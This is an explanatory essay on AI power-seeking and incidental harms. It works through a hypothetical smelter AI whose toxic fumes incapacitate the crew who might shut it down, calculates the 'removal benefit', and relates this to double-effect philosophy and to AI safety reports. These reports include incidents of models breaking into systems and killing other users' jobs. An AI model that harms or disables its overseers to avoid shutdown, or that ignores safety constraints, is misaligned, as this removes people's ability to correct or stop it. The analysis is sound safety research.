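# Incidental harms to human overseers that also remove obstacles to an AI goal

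## How can a harm be unintended and still help an AI reach its goal?

Incidental harms are injuries and losses that an AI causes while pursuing a goal that does not call for them. For example, an AI that runs a factory may poison a river because the cheapest way to make its product pollutes the water. Most such harms don't help the AI, but some do, because the people hurt could otherwise have stopped it, noticed what it was doing, or competed with it for something it needed. Writers on AI safety often distinguish an AI that is careless about people from one that is trying to gain power over them. This distinction is harder to apply when an AI incidentally harms the people in charge, because the AI was not aiming for power, but what it gained could make its carelessness look like a bid for power.

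### Overseers, recklessness and power

An overseer is a person able to watch, correct or stop an AI system, such as an operator beside an emergency switch or an engineer who reads the logs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests for autonomous AI systems, treats oversight as a practical ability to monitor, understand and correct such a system, and notes that this ability shrinks as the system gains autonomy and tools. In *The Veto Variable*, a single-author preprint, Clark (2026) splits the human power to override an AI into capacity (the switch exists and someone can throw it) and propensity (how likely someone is to throw it). An operator lying unconscious in a furnace's control room has lost that capacity, even though she still has full authority over the furnace.

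The usual reference point for power-seeking is Carlsmith's (2021) report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It defines misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways that its designers did not intend and that arise from problems with its objectives. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Money and computing time would qualify. Other researchers have adopted the wording, including in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023). In the chapters based on this definition, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over resources, options or people because control helps with the goal.

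Carlsmith also gives an example of bad behaviour that falls outside his definition. An AI manages an electrical grid that its designers want to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. People in the dark town may suffer badly, but the AI does not break into other computers to improve its planning or resist the engineers who come to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith considers such a system much less dangerous than a power-seeking one, because the damage it can do is limited by the power it already has, and it will not resist when people try to stop it. Elsewhere in the report, he contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the clean-up, with power-seeking AI, which would try to undermine people's efforts to stop it.

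The grid AI is an example of reckless misalignment, in which an AI pursues a goal with too little regard for the harm it does, but without trying to gain power over people. The AI company Anthropic uses a similar notion for its own models. In its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic describes recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task" and reports no sign of goals beyond the task. Anthropic's usage is looser than the definition of reckless misalignment above. In the April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, it calls "recklessness" a shorthand for ignoring obvious or explicit safety constraints, and adds that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning. The word therefore describes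 conduct, which may not be enough to show whether an AI was seeking power, because that depends partly on why it acted.

Some risk analysts leave the AI's reasons aside. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) marks intent as "variable" in its scenario of a sudden loss of control, which requires only that the AI be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. This is enough for counting casualties. Carlsmith cares whether the harm was intended because people will later try to contain the damage, and an AI that opposes them poses a different problem from one that does not.

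A harm can be unintended by an AI's designers or by the AI itself. Carlsmith calls behaviour unintended if the designers did not mean the system to behave that way. An AI could deliberately injure its operators, and the injury would still be unintended in this sense. The harder question is whether the AI itself aimed at the harm. A harm is incidental from the AI's side if its plan does not aim at the harm, whatever the designers wanted.

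### Where a harm stands in a plan

One way to sort harms is to ask what the AI would lose if the plan went ahead but nobody got hurt. In Carlsmith's grid case it would lose nothing. If everyone in the dark town owned a generator, the AI would still send that town's electricity to the other town, and its objectives would be just as well satisfied. A real episode in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview seems to have the same structure. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job on a server. The model did so in a way that took down all similar jobs, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful, and the other users' losses did not help it fulfill the request.

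At the opposite extreme, the AI's plan depends on the harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer as fast as possible. The system gives every living human tumours because that is the quickest way to run medical trials on millions of untested compounds. The AI need not bear anyone malice, and its final goal is still a cure, but the trials require the tumours, so if they failed to develop, the AI would have to cause them some other way.

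A dual-role harm falls between these. The plan does not aim at this harm, but the harm raises the plan's expected utility by removing an obstacle. It can remove interference, as when an AI clears land by burning scrub and the smoke hospitalizes the rangers who would have called off the burn. It can remove oversight, as when an AI that manages a chemical store switches to a cheaper solvent that makes the night inspector ill, so head office never receives the readings that would have led it to cancel the change. It can also remove competition, as when an AI directs a fishing fleet towards the largest possible catch and exhaust from its boats sickens rival crews, who stay in port and leave more fish for the AI's fleet.

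In each of these stories, the AI had an ordinary reason for the step that did the damage. One AI burned scrub to clear it, and the smoke harmed the rangers. But unlike the grid AI, which had nothing to lose if the townspeople with generators stayed well, this AI would lose something if the rangers stayed well. The size of that loss can be calculated.

### The smelter

Suppose an AI runs a smelter, and its only goal is to produce as much metal as possible. It can run the furnace hot or cool. A hot run yields 100 units of metal, and its fumes overcome the crew in the control room. A cool run yields less and harms nobody. If the crew were unharmed during a hot run, they would shut it down with probability 0.3, and a shutdown would reduce the yield from 100 units to 40. They do not shut down cool runs.

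The AI compares plans by their expected utility, which is the value to the agent of each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability and added up. Here the value is simply the amount of metal. A hot run with the crew overcome is worth 100, since nobody is in a state to stop it. To find what the crew's collapse contributes, imagine the same run with the crew in good respirators. Seven times in ten the run finishes and yields 100, and three times in ten the crew stop it and it yields 40:

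0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82

The removal benefit is the expected utility of a plan if the people are harmed minus its expected utility if they are unharmed, leaving out any dislike of harm itself. For the hot run, it is 100 − 82 = 18 units of metal. This equals the chance of a shutdown times the metal a shutdown would lose, 0.3 × 60. If the fumes only weakened the crew and lowered the chance of a shutdown from 0.3 to 0.1, the removal benefit would be 0.2 × 60 = 12 units.

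Clark calculates the discount for human override in the same way. If people would intervene with probability v, and an intervention would reduce the agent's attainment of its goal by L on average, then their power to intervene lowers its expected attainment by d = vL. With v at 0.3 and L at 60, d is 18. The removal benefit equals this discount when the harm reduces the probability of intervention to zero and has no other effect on the goal. Clark thinks it is a mistake to look for hostility in the AI, because the discount applies to any agent that values metal and expects the crew to reduce how much it gets.

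The sum assumes that a single number can represent an agent's preferences. Clark lists the conditions for this: the agent can rank any two outcomes, its rankings do not run in circles, they contain no sudden jumps, and its preference between two gambles does not change when the same third gamble is mixed into both. An agent that breaks these conditions has no expected utility to maximise. Carlsmith explicitly avoids assuming that a dangerous AI would be a maximiser of this kind, and assumes only that it makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. The smelter AI is therefore an idealisation, but it is useful because everything that motivates it appears in the sum.

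The removal benefit can also be negative. In the smelter example, the crew affect metal output only through the risk of a shutdown. If they also saved an average of 20 units per run by catching furnace faults that the AI would have missed, the AI would lose 20 units and gain 18 from their collapse, so the removal benefit would be −2. The AI would then have a slight reason to prevent their collapse. Clark makes the same exception more generally: his discount applies to an agent that sees human intervention as pure interference, and it can turn negative for an agent that expects people to correct its mistakes.

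The harm cost is the amount by which the agent's own utility falls because people get hurt. It is also zero for now, because the smelter AI is indifferent to the crew's health, including whether they collapse.

The smelter AI also knows what the fumes will do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that an overseer ask an AI about the main side effects of its plan, but acknowledges that this would not help with accidental side effects the AI didn't know about. An AI that didn't know about the fumes would expect the crew to stay healthy and would value the hot run at 82. If it were offered a cool run worth 90, it would choose that and hurt nobody. The better-informed AI recognizes that the hot run is worth 100 and chooses it, so in this case the crew are harmed because the AI understands the plant better.

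### Idle and decisive benefits

A removal benefit may or may not affect what the agent does. In this example, the hot run yields 100 if the crew is overcome and 82 if respirators protect them. If the cool run yields 75, the AI runs hot in either case. The benefit is idle, because the agent would choose the same plan without it. If the cool run yields 90, the AI runs hot only when the crew is unprotected. The benefit is then decisive, because without it the agent would choose another plan. This happens whenever the cool run is worth more than 82 and less than 100. Below that range the AI runs hot even if the crew is protected, and above it the AI chooses the cool run even if the crew is unprotected.

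The fumes, the crew and the 18 units are the same in both versions, which differ only in the plan the AI turned down. So to tell whether the crew's collapse affected the AI's choice, an observer would have to know what else the AI could have done. Even a complete account of what the AI gained from the hot run would not be enough.

Carlsmith came to put weight on that kind of comparison in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, which says that some of his earlier work was too vague about incentives. He now argues that we have to compare an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan that involves seeking power in problematic ways, with its best option that does not. Showing that some part of its motivations gives it some incentive to seek power is not enough. The comparison includes the chance of success, the value of success, the AI's view of failure, any inhibitions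 it has about the steps along the way, and how satisfactory the alternative is. By that standard, an attractive cool run is a safety measure. If the cool run is worth 75 to the AI, the crew is exposed whether or not their collapse is useful. At 90, it would have protected them if their collapse had not been worth 18 units. At 101, it protects them even though their collapse is useful.

Thorstad makes a related objection to the whole tradition of argument about power-seeking AI. Even if power would help with a wide range of goals, he argues, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The objection doesn't apply to the smelter AI, but only because the example stipulates a single goal and a harm cost of zero. The example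 therefore cannot show that real systems would behave this way. Clark, who is much more worried than Thorstad about the incentive, accepts this limit, writing that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." The example does show how little concern about harm would sometimes be enough to change the AI's choice. With the cool run at 90, any harm cost above 10 units would keep the furnace cool. With the cool run at 75, the harm cost would have to exceed 25.

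### Obstacles to one plan and obstacles to any plan

So far the crew have objected only to hot runs. This makes them a plan-made obstacle, meaning that they would interfere only because of this plan. Running hot creates the risk of a shutdown, and the fumes then remove it. If the crew had been out sick for some unrelated reason on a day when the AI ran the furnace cool, their absence would not have helped the AI, because a cool run is worth 90 whoever is in the control room.

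Now suppose the crew might shut down any run, hot or cool, with the same probability of 0.3 and the same loss of 60, perhaps because the owners are thinking of closing the plant. The crew are then a standing obstacle, one that might get in the way of any plan. A cool run that yields 90 is now worth 90 − 18 = 72 with the crew at their posts. The hot run is still worth 100 because its fumes overcome the crew, but it would be worth 82 if they were protected.

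The benefit of removing the crew used to decide the AI's choice, but it no longer does. Without that benefit, the AI would compare 82 units for a hot run with 72 for a cool one, and would still run the furnace hot. But the crew's absence has become more valuable in another way, because it now adds 18 units at either setting. If the crew fell ill for an unrelated reason, the value of a cool run would rise from 72 to 90.

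If the cool run's yield rises to 105, it makes more metal than the hot run, which yields 100. The AI would choose the cool run if the crew stopped only hot runs. But if the crew might stop any run, the cool run is worth only 87, and the AI chooses the less productive hot run because it disables the crew. A plan-made obstacle can never lead the AI to choose the less productive run. The fumes can restore the value that the hot run lost to the crew's objection, but they cannot make it worth more than a higher-yield plan to which nobody objects.

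| Runs the crew might stop | Yield of a cool run | Worth of a cool run | Worth of a hot run, crew overcome | Worth of a hot run, crew unharmed | Removal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot runs only | 75 | 75 | 100 | 82 | 18, idle |
| Hot runs only | 90 | 90 | 100 | 82 | 18, decisive |
| Any run | 90 | 72 | 100 | 82 | 18, idle |
| Any run | 105 | 87 | 100 | 82 | 18, decisive |

Freedom from a standing obstacle comes much closer to what Carlsmith means by power, because it helps with whatever the AI might go on to do, while freedom from a plan-made obstacle helps only with hot runs. Clark's analysis concerns standing obstacles, because people can use the override he analyzes at any time and for any reason. His conclusions therefore apply more readily to a crew that might stop any run than to one that objects only to fumes.

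### The suspicion that the line collapses

One could argue that recklessness is no longer distinct from power-seeking when the people at risk are overseers. An AI that maximises expected utility counts every effect of a plan that bears on its goal. If a plan happens to disable people who might have interfered, the AI counts that effect in the plan's favour, so the harm is part of the reason it chooses the plan. An AI that picks a plan partly because the plan disables its overseers looks very much like an AI seeking power over them.

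The smelter example already raises some doubt about the third of those sentences. When the cool run yields 75, the crew's collapse adds 18 units to the hot run's total, but the AI would have chosen the hot run anyway. It is at least odd to call the collapse part of the reason for a choice that would have been the same without it. That reasoning doesn't apply when the cool run yields 90. If the collapse had then been worth nothing to the AI, it would have chosen the cool run and the crew would not have collapsed.

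The fourth sentence depends on what counts as "active efforts" in Carlsmith's sense. His list of things that a power-seeking AI might do includes weakening people's capacity to respond and directly harming them, and the smelter AI has done both. But it did so by turning up a furnace, which it had reason to do for the sake of the metal. Whether that was an effort to gain power depends partly on what it means to intend a harm, which philosophers disagree about, and partly on what the AI would have done if the fumes had drifted the other way.

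## Can an agent act because a harm will happen without intending it?

Most philosophical work on this question starts from the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Dual-role harms fit the doctrine awkwardly. The smelter AI doesn't aim at its crew's collapse, but the collapse, unlike an ordinary side effect, helps it make metal.

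### The two bombers

The standard illustration is a pair of bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will kill civilians who live nearby. Both expect the same number of deaths with the same certainty. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect condemn the terror bomber but may excuse the tactical bomber, because only the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths. They excuse a side effect only if the good is large enough to make up for the harm, and most also expect the bomber to look for a less harmful way of achieving that good. The Catholic tradition never permits intending harms like the terror bomber's, while some secular versions only require a stronger justification for them than for side effects.

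You can't tell from a bomber's target whether he intends to kill civilians. The philosopher Frances Kamm, in *Failures of Just War Theory*, imagines a terror bomber without enough fuel to fly over the children he wants to kill. He bombs a munitions building instead, because he knows that its explosion will kill them. To people on the ground, this raid would look just like tactical bombing. Similarly, an AI could turn up a furnace either to make more metal or to get rid of the people in the control room, and the temperature gauge would read the same in both cases.

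Philosophers often separate such cases with the Counterfactual Test. They imagine that the harm would not occur but everything else would stay the same, and ask whether a rational agent would then have a reason not to act. The terror bomber would, since a raid that killed nobody would frighten nobody, but the tactical bomber would fly anyway. In the smelter case, the test separates decisive benefits from idle ones. An AI that would run the furnace hot even if respirators protected the crew does not intend their collapse, while an AI that would switch to a cool run does. If the test is right, every decisive dual-role harm is intended, but Kamm thinks the test is wrong.

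### An extra bit of track

Her reasons come from the trolley problem. In the original case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may turn it. The one person's death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

In Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 Loop Case, the side track curves back towards the five. If the side track were empty, the trolley would kill them from the other direction. The trolley stops only because it hits the one. Liao explains in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* that the doctrine of double effect seems to forbid turning the trolley, because hitting the one is what saves the five. Thomson thought turning it was still permissible, since an extra bit of track could hardly make a moral difference, and she concluded that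 philosophers should give up the doctrine.

Her intuition about the case is less secure than her argument needs. Otsuka notes in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (2008) that most moral philosophers who have given a view agree with her. But respondents to an online survey by Marc Hauser split about evenly on a case modelled on Loop, while around 90 per cent of them approved of turning the trolley in the original case.

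### Kamm's third effect

Kamm accepted Thomson's verdict on Loop but wanted to keep a moral rule against intending harm. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur. Someone who acts because an effect will occur relies on it and wouldn't act without it but, according to Kamm, need not intend it.

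Frances Kamm's main example is the Party Case. Some people want to throw a party to have fun, but it will leave a big mess, and they wouldn't hold it if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help with the cleaning. So they hold the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

Kamm describes the same structure in terms of reasons. The hosts' primary reason for the party is fun. The mess is a defeater, a consideration that would make that reason insufficient. The guests' sense of debt defeats this defeater, which keeps the primary reason strong enough to act on. The sense of debt therefore gives the hosts a secondary reason for the party, although producing it is not their goal.

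The hosts would cancel the party if the guests were not going to feel indebted, so the Counterfactual Test counts the guests' indebtedness as intended. If Kamm is right that the hosts do not intend it, the test fails. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, replies that Kamm wrongly treats the test as a sufficient condition for intention. If it is only a necessary condition, an agent who would have gone ahead without the harm does not intend it, and an agent who would have stopped may or may not intend it. The smelter AI would then not intend the harm when the benefit makes no difference to its decision, but the test would leave open whether it intends the harm when the benefit is decisive.

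The Party Case involves only a small evil, but Kamm wanted the doctrine to cover serious ones. Markoč quotes a definition in which a greater good may justify a lesser evil that the agent doesn't intend but relies on as a condition of acting. The definition covers both harming people and involving them in something that foreseeably harms them.

Kamm then reads Loop as another Party Case. The bystander's primary reason for turning the trolley is to stop it from hitting the five from the front. Turning it creates a new problem, because the trolley will now come at the five from behind, but hitting the person on the side track will stop it. So the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the one, but not in order to hit him.

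### What people do when they intend something

After rejecting the Counterfactual Test, Kamm took another way to recognise intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who connects intentions with what people go on to think and do. On her reading of Bratman, people who intend an outcome look for means to it, and if one means fails, they try another. If they are rational, they also drop any other intentions that conflict with that outcome.

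Kamm argues that the bystander in Loop does none of these things. He only notices that turning the trolley away from the five will cause it to hit the one person without his doing anything more, and he doesn't look for ways to bring that about.

To show that he need not keep trying either, she adds the Extra Push Case. Suppose that the redirected trolley would jump over the one person and carry on round the loop to the five. A further push would make it hit him. The push isn't needed to turn the trolley away from the front of the five, so anybody who gave it would be giving it especially to hit the one, and would clearly intend to hit him. Kamm thinks that someone could be willing to turn the trolley and unwilling to give the push. (Whether an agent that maximises expected utility could be unwilling is a separate matter.)

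The bystander could turn the trolley and then try to pull the one person off the track. If the rescue failed, the five would survive because the trolley hit him. If it succeeded, the five would be no worse off than before the trolley was turned, and they would have had some chance of being saved. Intending to rescue the man conflicts with intending that the trolley hit him, so Kamm concludes that the bystander doesn't intend the hit.

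The rescue requirement is harder for the smelter AI to meet than the rest of Kamm's account. Her bystander reasons that passing up a chance to save the one would amount to intending that he be hit. An AI that is indifferent to its crew has no reason to save them, and it has a reason not to if healthy crew members might shut the furnace down. If it could clear the fumes from the control room by pressing a button and didn't, then by the bystander's reasoning it would intend the collapse, even if it had turned up the furnace only for the metal.

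### Grief at the munitions plant

The closest philosophical match to a dual-role harm is a case known as Munitions Grief, which Kamm describes in a footnote to her article on just war. Bombers destroy a munitions plant, and children die as a side effect. The children's parents would have rebuilt the plant immediately, but they are too grief-stricken. The deaths are therefore necessary for the plant to stay destroyed, although they played no part in destroying it.

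Kamm contrasts this with a case of Thomson's, in which a pilot bombs a site that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The enemy sues for peace because of the children's deaths, not the lost munitions. Kamm thinks the bombing can be permissible because losing the factory could also have ended the war, and that result could have justified the deaths by itself. Munitions Grief has no such alternative, because without the deaths the parents would rebuild the plant and the raid would have achieved little.

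Kamm nevertheless believes that Munitions Grief differs morally from terror bombing, because the deaths only sustain the good effect. The bombs wreck the plant and the grief keeps it from being rebuilt, whereas in terror bombing the deaths produce the fear that ends the war. She allows that causing a harm can be permissible when the harm is needed to sustain a greater good.

The smelter works in much the same way. Heat produces the metal, and the crew's collapse prevents them from cutting production short. Like the parents, the crew would have undone some of what the plan achieved. The parents would rebuild only because someone bombed their plant, so the plan creates its own obstacle, as it does when a crew objects only to hot runs. But the bombing kills the parents' children, whereas the smelter's fumes injure the crew, who are themselves the people who might interfere. This makes it easier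 to suspect the AI of aiming at them, although the harm plays the same causal role in both cases.

In the same article, Kamm argues that an act's permissibility depends on whether the act has properties that justify it, and not at all on the agent's state of mind. She discusses Thomson's case of a bombardier who accepts a mission against a munitions plant only because he has always wanted to kill some children. Kamm says that if destroying the plant justifies the children's deaths, there is no need to find a bombardier with better motives. Markoč, whose dissertation argues that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, reports that Kamm no longer accepts the doctrine of triple effect.

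This change of mind affects the smelter case less than one might expect, because hardly anyone would defend the hot run as permissible. In another of Kamm's cases, someone is rushing five dying people to hospital in a car that unavoidably emits deadly fumes, which will kill a person stuck at the side of the road. Kamm thinks the driver may not proceed, although the death would be an unintended side effect and five people would live. If saving five lives doesn't justify releasing deadly fumes, producing a few more units of metal certainly doesn't. For an AI, intention matters for a different reason, because it bears on whether the AI was seeking power.

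### Is Loop really like a party?

Several critics accept what Kamm says about the party but deny that it carries over to the trolley. Liao objects that nobody would have the primary reason that Kamm assigns to the bystander. Being hit from behind is as deadly as being hit from the front, and the bystander has the same reason to prevent both. He wants the trolley not to hit the five at all, and he achieves this by having it hit the one. By contrast, it is quite believable that a host wants to have fun and regards the guests' help only as a way to stop the mess from spoiling it.

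Otsuka makes a similar point by setting aside the fact that the trolley will stop when it hits the one person. Without that fact, turning the trolley does nothing to reduce the danger to the five. He agrees with Kamm about the Party Case, reasoning that people don't do something in order to mitigate the bad consequences of doing it. It would be strange to throw a party in order to have the mess from it cleaned up.

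Markoč adds that the guests' indebtedness is a means to a clean house and not to the fun, whereas hitting the one is a means to saving the five. Kamm had tried to make the two cases more alike with a second version of the party. Markoč thinks a proper analogue would be a party whose purpose was to teach the guests about reciprocity. Their feeling of debt would then be a means to that purpose, and it would no longer be clear that the host didn't intend them to feel indebted.

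Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, objects that Loop contains no defeater. Since the one person is on the side track, the trolley was never going to reach the five from behind. A bystander who didn't know about him would think the five were in danger from behind, but learning about him would show that they weren't. In the party case, by contrast, there really is a mess that somebody has to clean up. Pruss concludes only that Kamm's account of defeaters can't show that the bystander acts without intending the collision, not that the bystander does intend it.

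The smelter case resembles the party under Otsuka's subtraction, because if the crew stayed well during a hot run, the AI would still get its extra metal most of the time. The hot run therefore helps the AI's goal in a way that doesn't depend on the collapse. Pruss's point makes the case look more like Loop, because the crew collapse before anyone reaches the switch, so the shutdown never becomes a threat, just as the trolley never threatens the five from behind. But this may only show that the term "defeater" was used loosely, since the AI benefits equally from the crew's removal whether or not we say the shutdown was ever a danger.

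It may be harder to find a primary reason in an agent that maximises expected utility. The hosts care about fun and also dislike cleaning, and Kamm can point to the one they are pursuing. The smelter AI cares only about metal. It counts the metal that the heat would add and the metal that a shutdown would take away in one total. If its end is simply the largest total, a decisive collapse contributes to that end as directly as the heat does. Otsuka considers a similar challenge about trolleys, that the bystander's real goal is to minimise the number of deaths. He answers that the goal can be to save the five, subject to limits that don't depend on numbers alone. Someone without such limits, he says, wouldn't hesitate to kill a person by toppling him from a bridge to stop the trolley. The smelter AI has no such limits. Since its preferences don't show a primary reason, a defender of Kamm would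 have to find one in how the plan works, where heat makes metal and the collapse doesn't.

### A tray of nuts

Liao also attacks the signs of intention that Kamm takes from Bratman. In his Mortal Enemy Case, a guest at a party notices by chance that a tray contains nuts to which his mortal enemy is fatally allergic. The enemy, who doesn't know about the nuts, asks him to pass the tray, and he does. The guest never looked for a way to kill his enemy. He only noticed that passing the tray, as good manners require, would kill him without any extra effort. Yet the guest plainly intends to kill him. In a second version, the guest would not try another method if his enemy decided not to eat the nuts, but he still intends the killing when he passes the tray.

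If Liao is right, being unwilling to give an extra push doesn't prove that someone lacked the intention. Markoč agrees that people can intend something without being committed to trying again, since some intentions are conditional. He also argues that Kamm's three signs together wouldn't prove that someone had the intention. For example, a doctor might compare different kinds of chemotherapy, all of which damage the patient's organs, without intending the damage.

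The example of the nuts weakens the smelter AI's defence more than it proves that the AI intended harm. We call the guest a killer because he wants his enemy dead. The smelter AI doesn't want its crew hurt, so a reader who is sure about the guest can still be unsure about the AI. We also have reason to distrust quick judgments about intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe which found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. They may say that someone who turned a trolley onto a workman intended his death if the aim was to spare a rare wildflower, but not if it was to save five people. People would strongly disapprove of an AI that gassed its crew for a little more metal, so they may be more likely to say it intended the harm.

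### Does the distinction matter morally?

Liao doubts that acting because of a harm is any better than acting in order to cause it, even if the two are different. In his Dinner Case, someone invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. His aim is to have a good time, but he would not invite the friend if he expected to pay, and he knows the friend will insist on paying. His reasons have the same structure as the party hosts', and it looks as if he is taking advantage of his friend. Liao then supposes that the inviter has resolved not to hint at the size of the bill and to refuse the friend's first offer to pay it. This rules out the equivalent of an extra push, but he still seems to be using his friend for his money.

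Kamm defends the party by arguing that the guests only remove a problem they brought themselves, and would otherwise leave the hosts worse off than if there had been no party. She contrasts this with becoming better off than one would have been without the other people. Liao replies that friends are not supposed to be satisfied with breaking even. He also raises a more general objection about the trolley case, asking why it would be acceptable to use a person to defeat a threat to an aim if it is wrong to use him to achieve that aim.

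Masek (2010), in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, argues that the distinction between effects that people intend and effects that motivate them matters morally. He uses a strict definition, on which a person intends an effect only if it is their end or they believe it is part of the causal sequence leading to that end. He bases his argument on the view that whether an action is permissible depends at least partly on how it forms the agent's character, rather than on intuitions about contrived cases.

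On Masek's definition, whether the AI in the smelter case intends the collapse depends on whether the collapse is part of the sequence that leads to the metal. The heat certainly is. The collapse contributes by preventing people from stopping the furnace, and it is not obvious whether that makes it part of the sequence. Kamm's distinction between producing and sustaining an effect is one way to exclude it. Someone who thinks that removing an obstacle is as much a cause as lighting a fire will include it, and must then say that the AI intends it.

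In a 2020 post, Pruss suggests that triple effect may just be double effect with a particular way of deciding whether the good is proportionate to the harm. In his example, a hungry bear is about to eat Bob, and Alice's leg is trapped under a tree. You can save her leg only by moving the tree at once, but if you do, the bear will look up and eat Carl instead of Bob. A leg isn't worth a life, so if you could count only the good you intend, you would have to leave Alice there. Pruss thinks you may also count Bob's survival, although you don't intend it and it comes about through Carl's death.

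He adds that the intended good must not be trivial compared with the harm. For example, it would be wrong to cause the same exchange of victims to pick up a penny. In an earlier post, a prisoner considers eating a mint, knowing that lifting it will start the timer on a bomb in one stranger's cell and lead the jailer to switch off the one in another stranger's cell. The number of deaths stays the same, but Pruss says that eating the mint would trivialise the life of the person who dies. The smelter AI clearly fails this condition. Its intended good is a little extra metal, and the only further benefit of the crew's collapse is that the AI gets to keep that metal. Pruss's version of the doctrine therefore condemns the hot run whether or not the AI intended the collapse.

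### Using people and getting them out of the way

So far the crew's injury and their absence from the switch have occurred together, but the AI only needs them to be absent. If they fell asleep and woke up healthy after the run, it would get just as much metal. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised the same difficulty about the terror bomber, who only needs civilians to seem dead until the war ends. If people intend only the minimum their plans require, hardly anyone intends to kill. Philippa Foot ridiculed this reasoning with the case of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave. The people trapped behind him cannot blow him up with dynamite and then claim that they only wanted him in small pieces.

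Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine of double effect by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, someone deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed by it. In indirect agency, he either intends nothing of the kind for them or what he intends doesn't contribute to their harm. Quinn holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification because the agent not only harms the victim but also offensively presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. On this account, a terror bomber can't excuse himself by saying that he only wanted the civilians to look dead, since he meant the bombs to hit them.

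Quinn also distinguishes between opportunistic and eliminative ways of doing this. An opportunistic agent benefits from the victims' presence, as the terror bomber does, because he couldn't carry out his plan in an empty city. An eliminative agent wants to remove an obstacle that the victims present, and would have been just as happy if they had never been there. Quinn regards opportunistic harm as harder to justify. Even on the least charitable reading, the smelter AI is an eliminative agent, because it would make just as much metal with nobody in the control room.

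Quinn's ranking concerns how badly an agent treats its victims, and it is a poor guide to how dangerous an AI is. An AI that uses people still needs them present, whereas an AI that gains from removing people in its way has a reason to remove its overseers in particular, since they are best placed to stop it.

Quinn's definition can also be too broad. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) describes Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date in the library without Sam sitting there. He lures Sam away with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Quinn's definition makes this harmful direct agency, because Jack deliberately moved Sam to serve his own purpose and Sam died as a result, but Jack was hardly aiming at evil. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) proposes that what the agent intends for the victim must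 itself be harmful, or the agent must believe that it will cause a significant harm or a high probability of one. Jack meets neither condition. The smelter AI knows what the fumes do, so if it means them to put the crew out of action, the injury counts against it on McMahan's version, even though harmless sleep would have served its purpose equally well.

McMahan and Quinn explain why an agent that intends to sideline people can't disown their injuries, but this applies only if the agent intends something for those people, which is still unsettled. Two of McMahan's cases show how much can depend on intention. In one, a person asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up his car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million risk of lightning. In the other, he makes the same request in the hope that lightning will strike and he will inherit. The uncle dies in both. The words, the risk and the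 chain of causes are the same, and only the nephew's intention makes the second request objectionable. The cases also show that an agent can intend something very unlikely, so the smelter AI can't defend itself by saying that the crew probably wouldn't have stopped the furnace anyway.

### Back to the control room

Kamm's defence works best for a crew that would stop only hot runs. If the cool run yields 90 units of metal, the AI has an ordinary reason to turn up the furnace, which is to get 10 more. As in the party case, the harm removes a problem that the plan itself caused. Otsuka's remark about the party also applies here. The AI can't be running the furnace hot to escape an objection that only a hot run would raise, because a cool run would escape it too. If the cool run yields only 75, the benefit is idle, and in Kamm's sense the AI does not even act because of the collapse.

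The defence fails when the crew might stop any run and the cool run yields 105. The hot run now makes less metal, so the AI has no primary reason to run hot that the collapse could protect. The shutdown risk is not a side effect of running hot, because it was there already. If we subtract the collapse, as Otsuka subtracts the collision in Loop, turning up the furnace only loses metal. This AI resembles Kamm's terror bomber who was short of fuel, because it does something that looks like ordinary production in order to incapacitate the crew.

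To explain this difference, we need to compare the AI's position after the collapse with its position before it acted. The collapse of a crew that objects only to hot runs removes an obstacle created by the AI's own plan, while the collapse of a crew that might stop any run removes one the AI already faced. Kamm's contrast with improving one's position beyond what it would have been without the other people does not explain the difference, because eliminative harm typically leaves the agent worse off than if those people had never existed, whether the obstacle is plan-made or standing. In an empty plant, for example, the AI could have run the furnace cool and made 105 units, but with the crew unconscious it makes 100.

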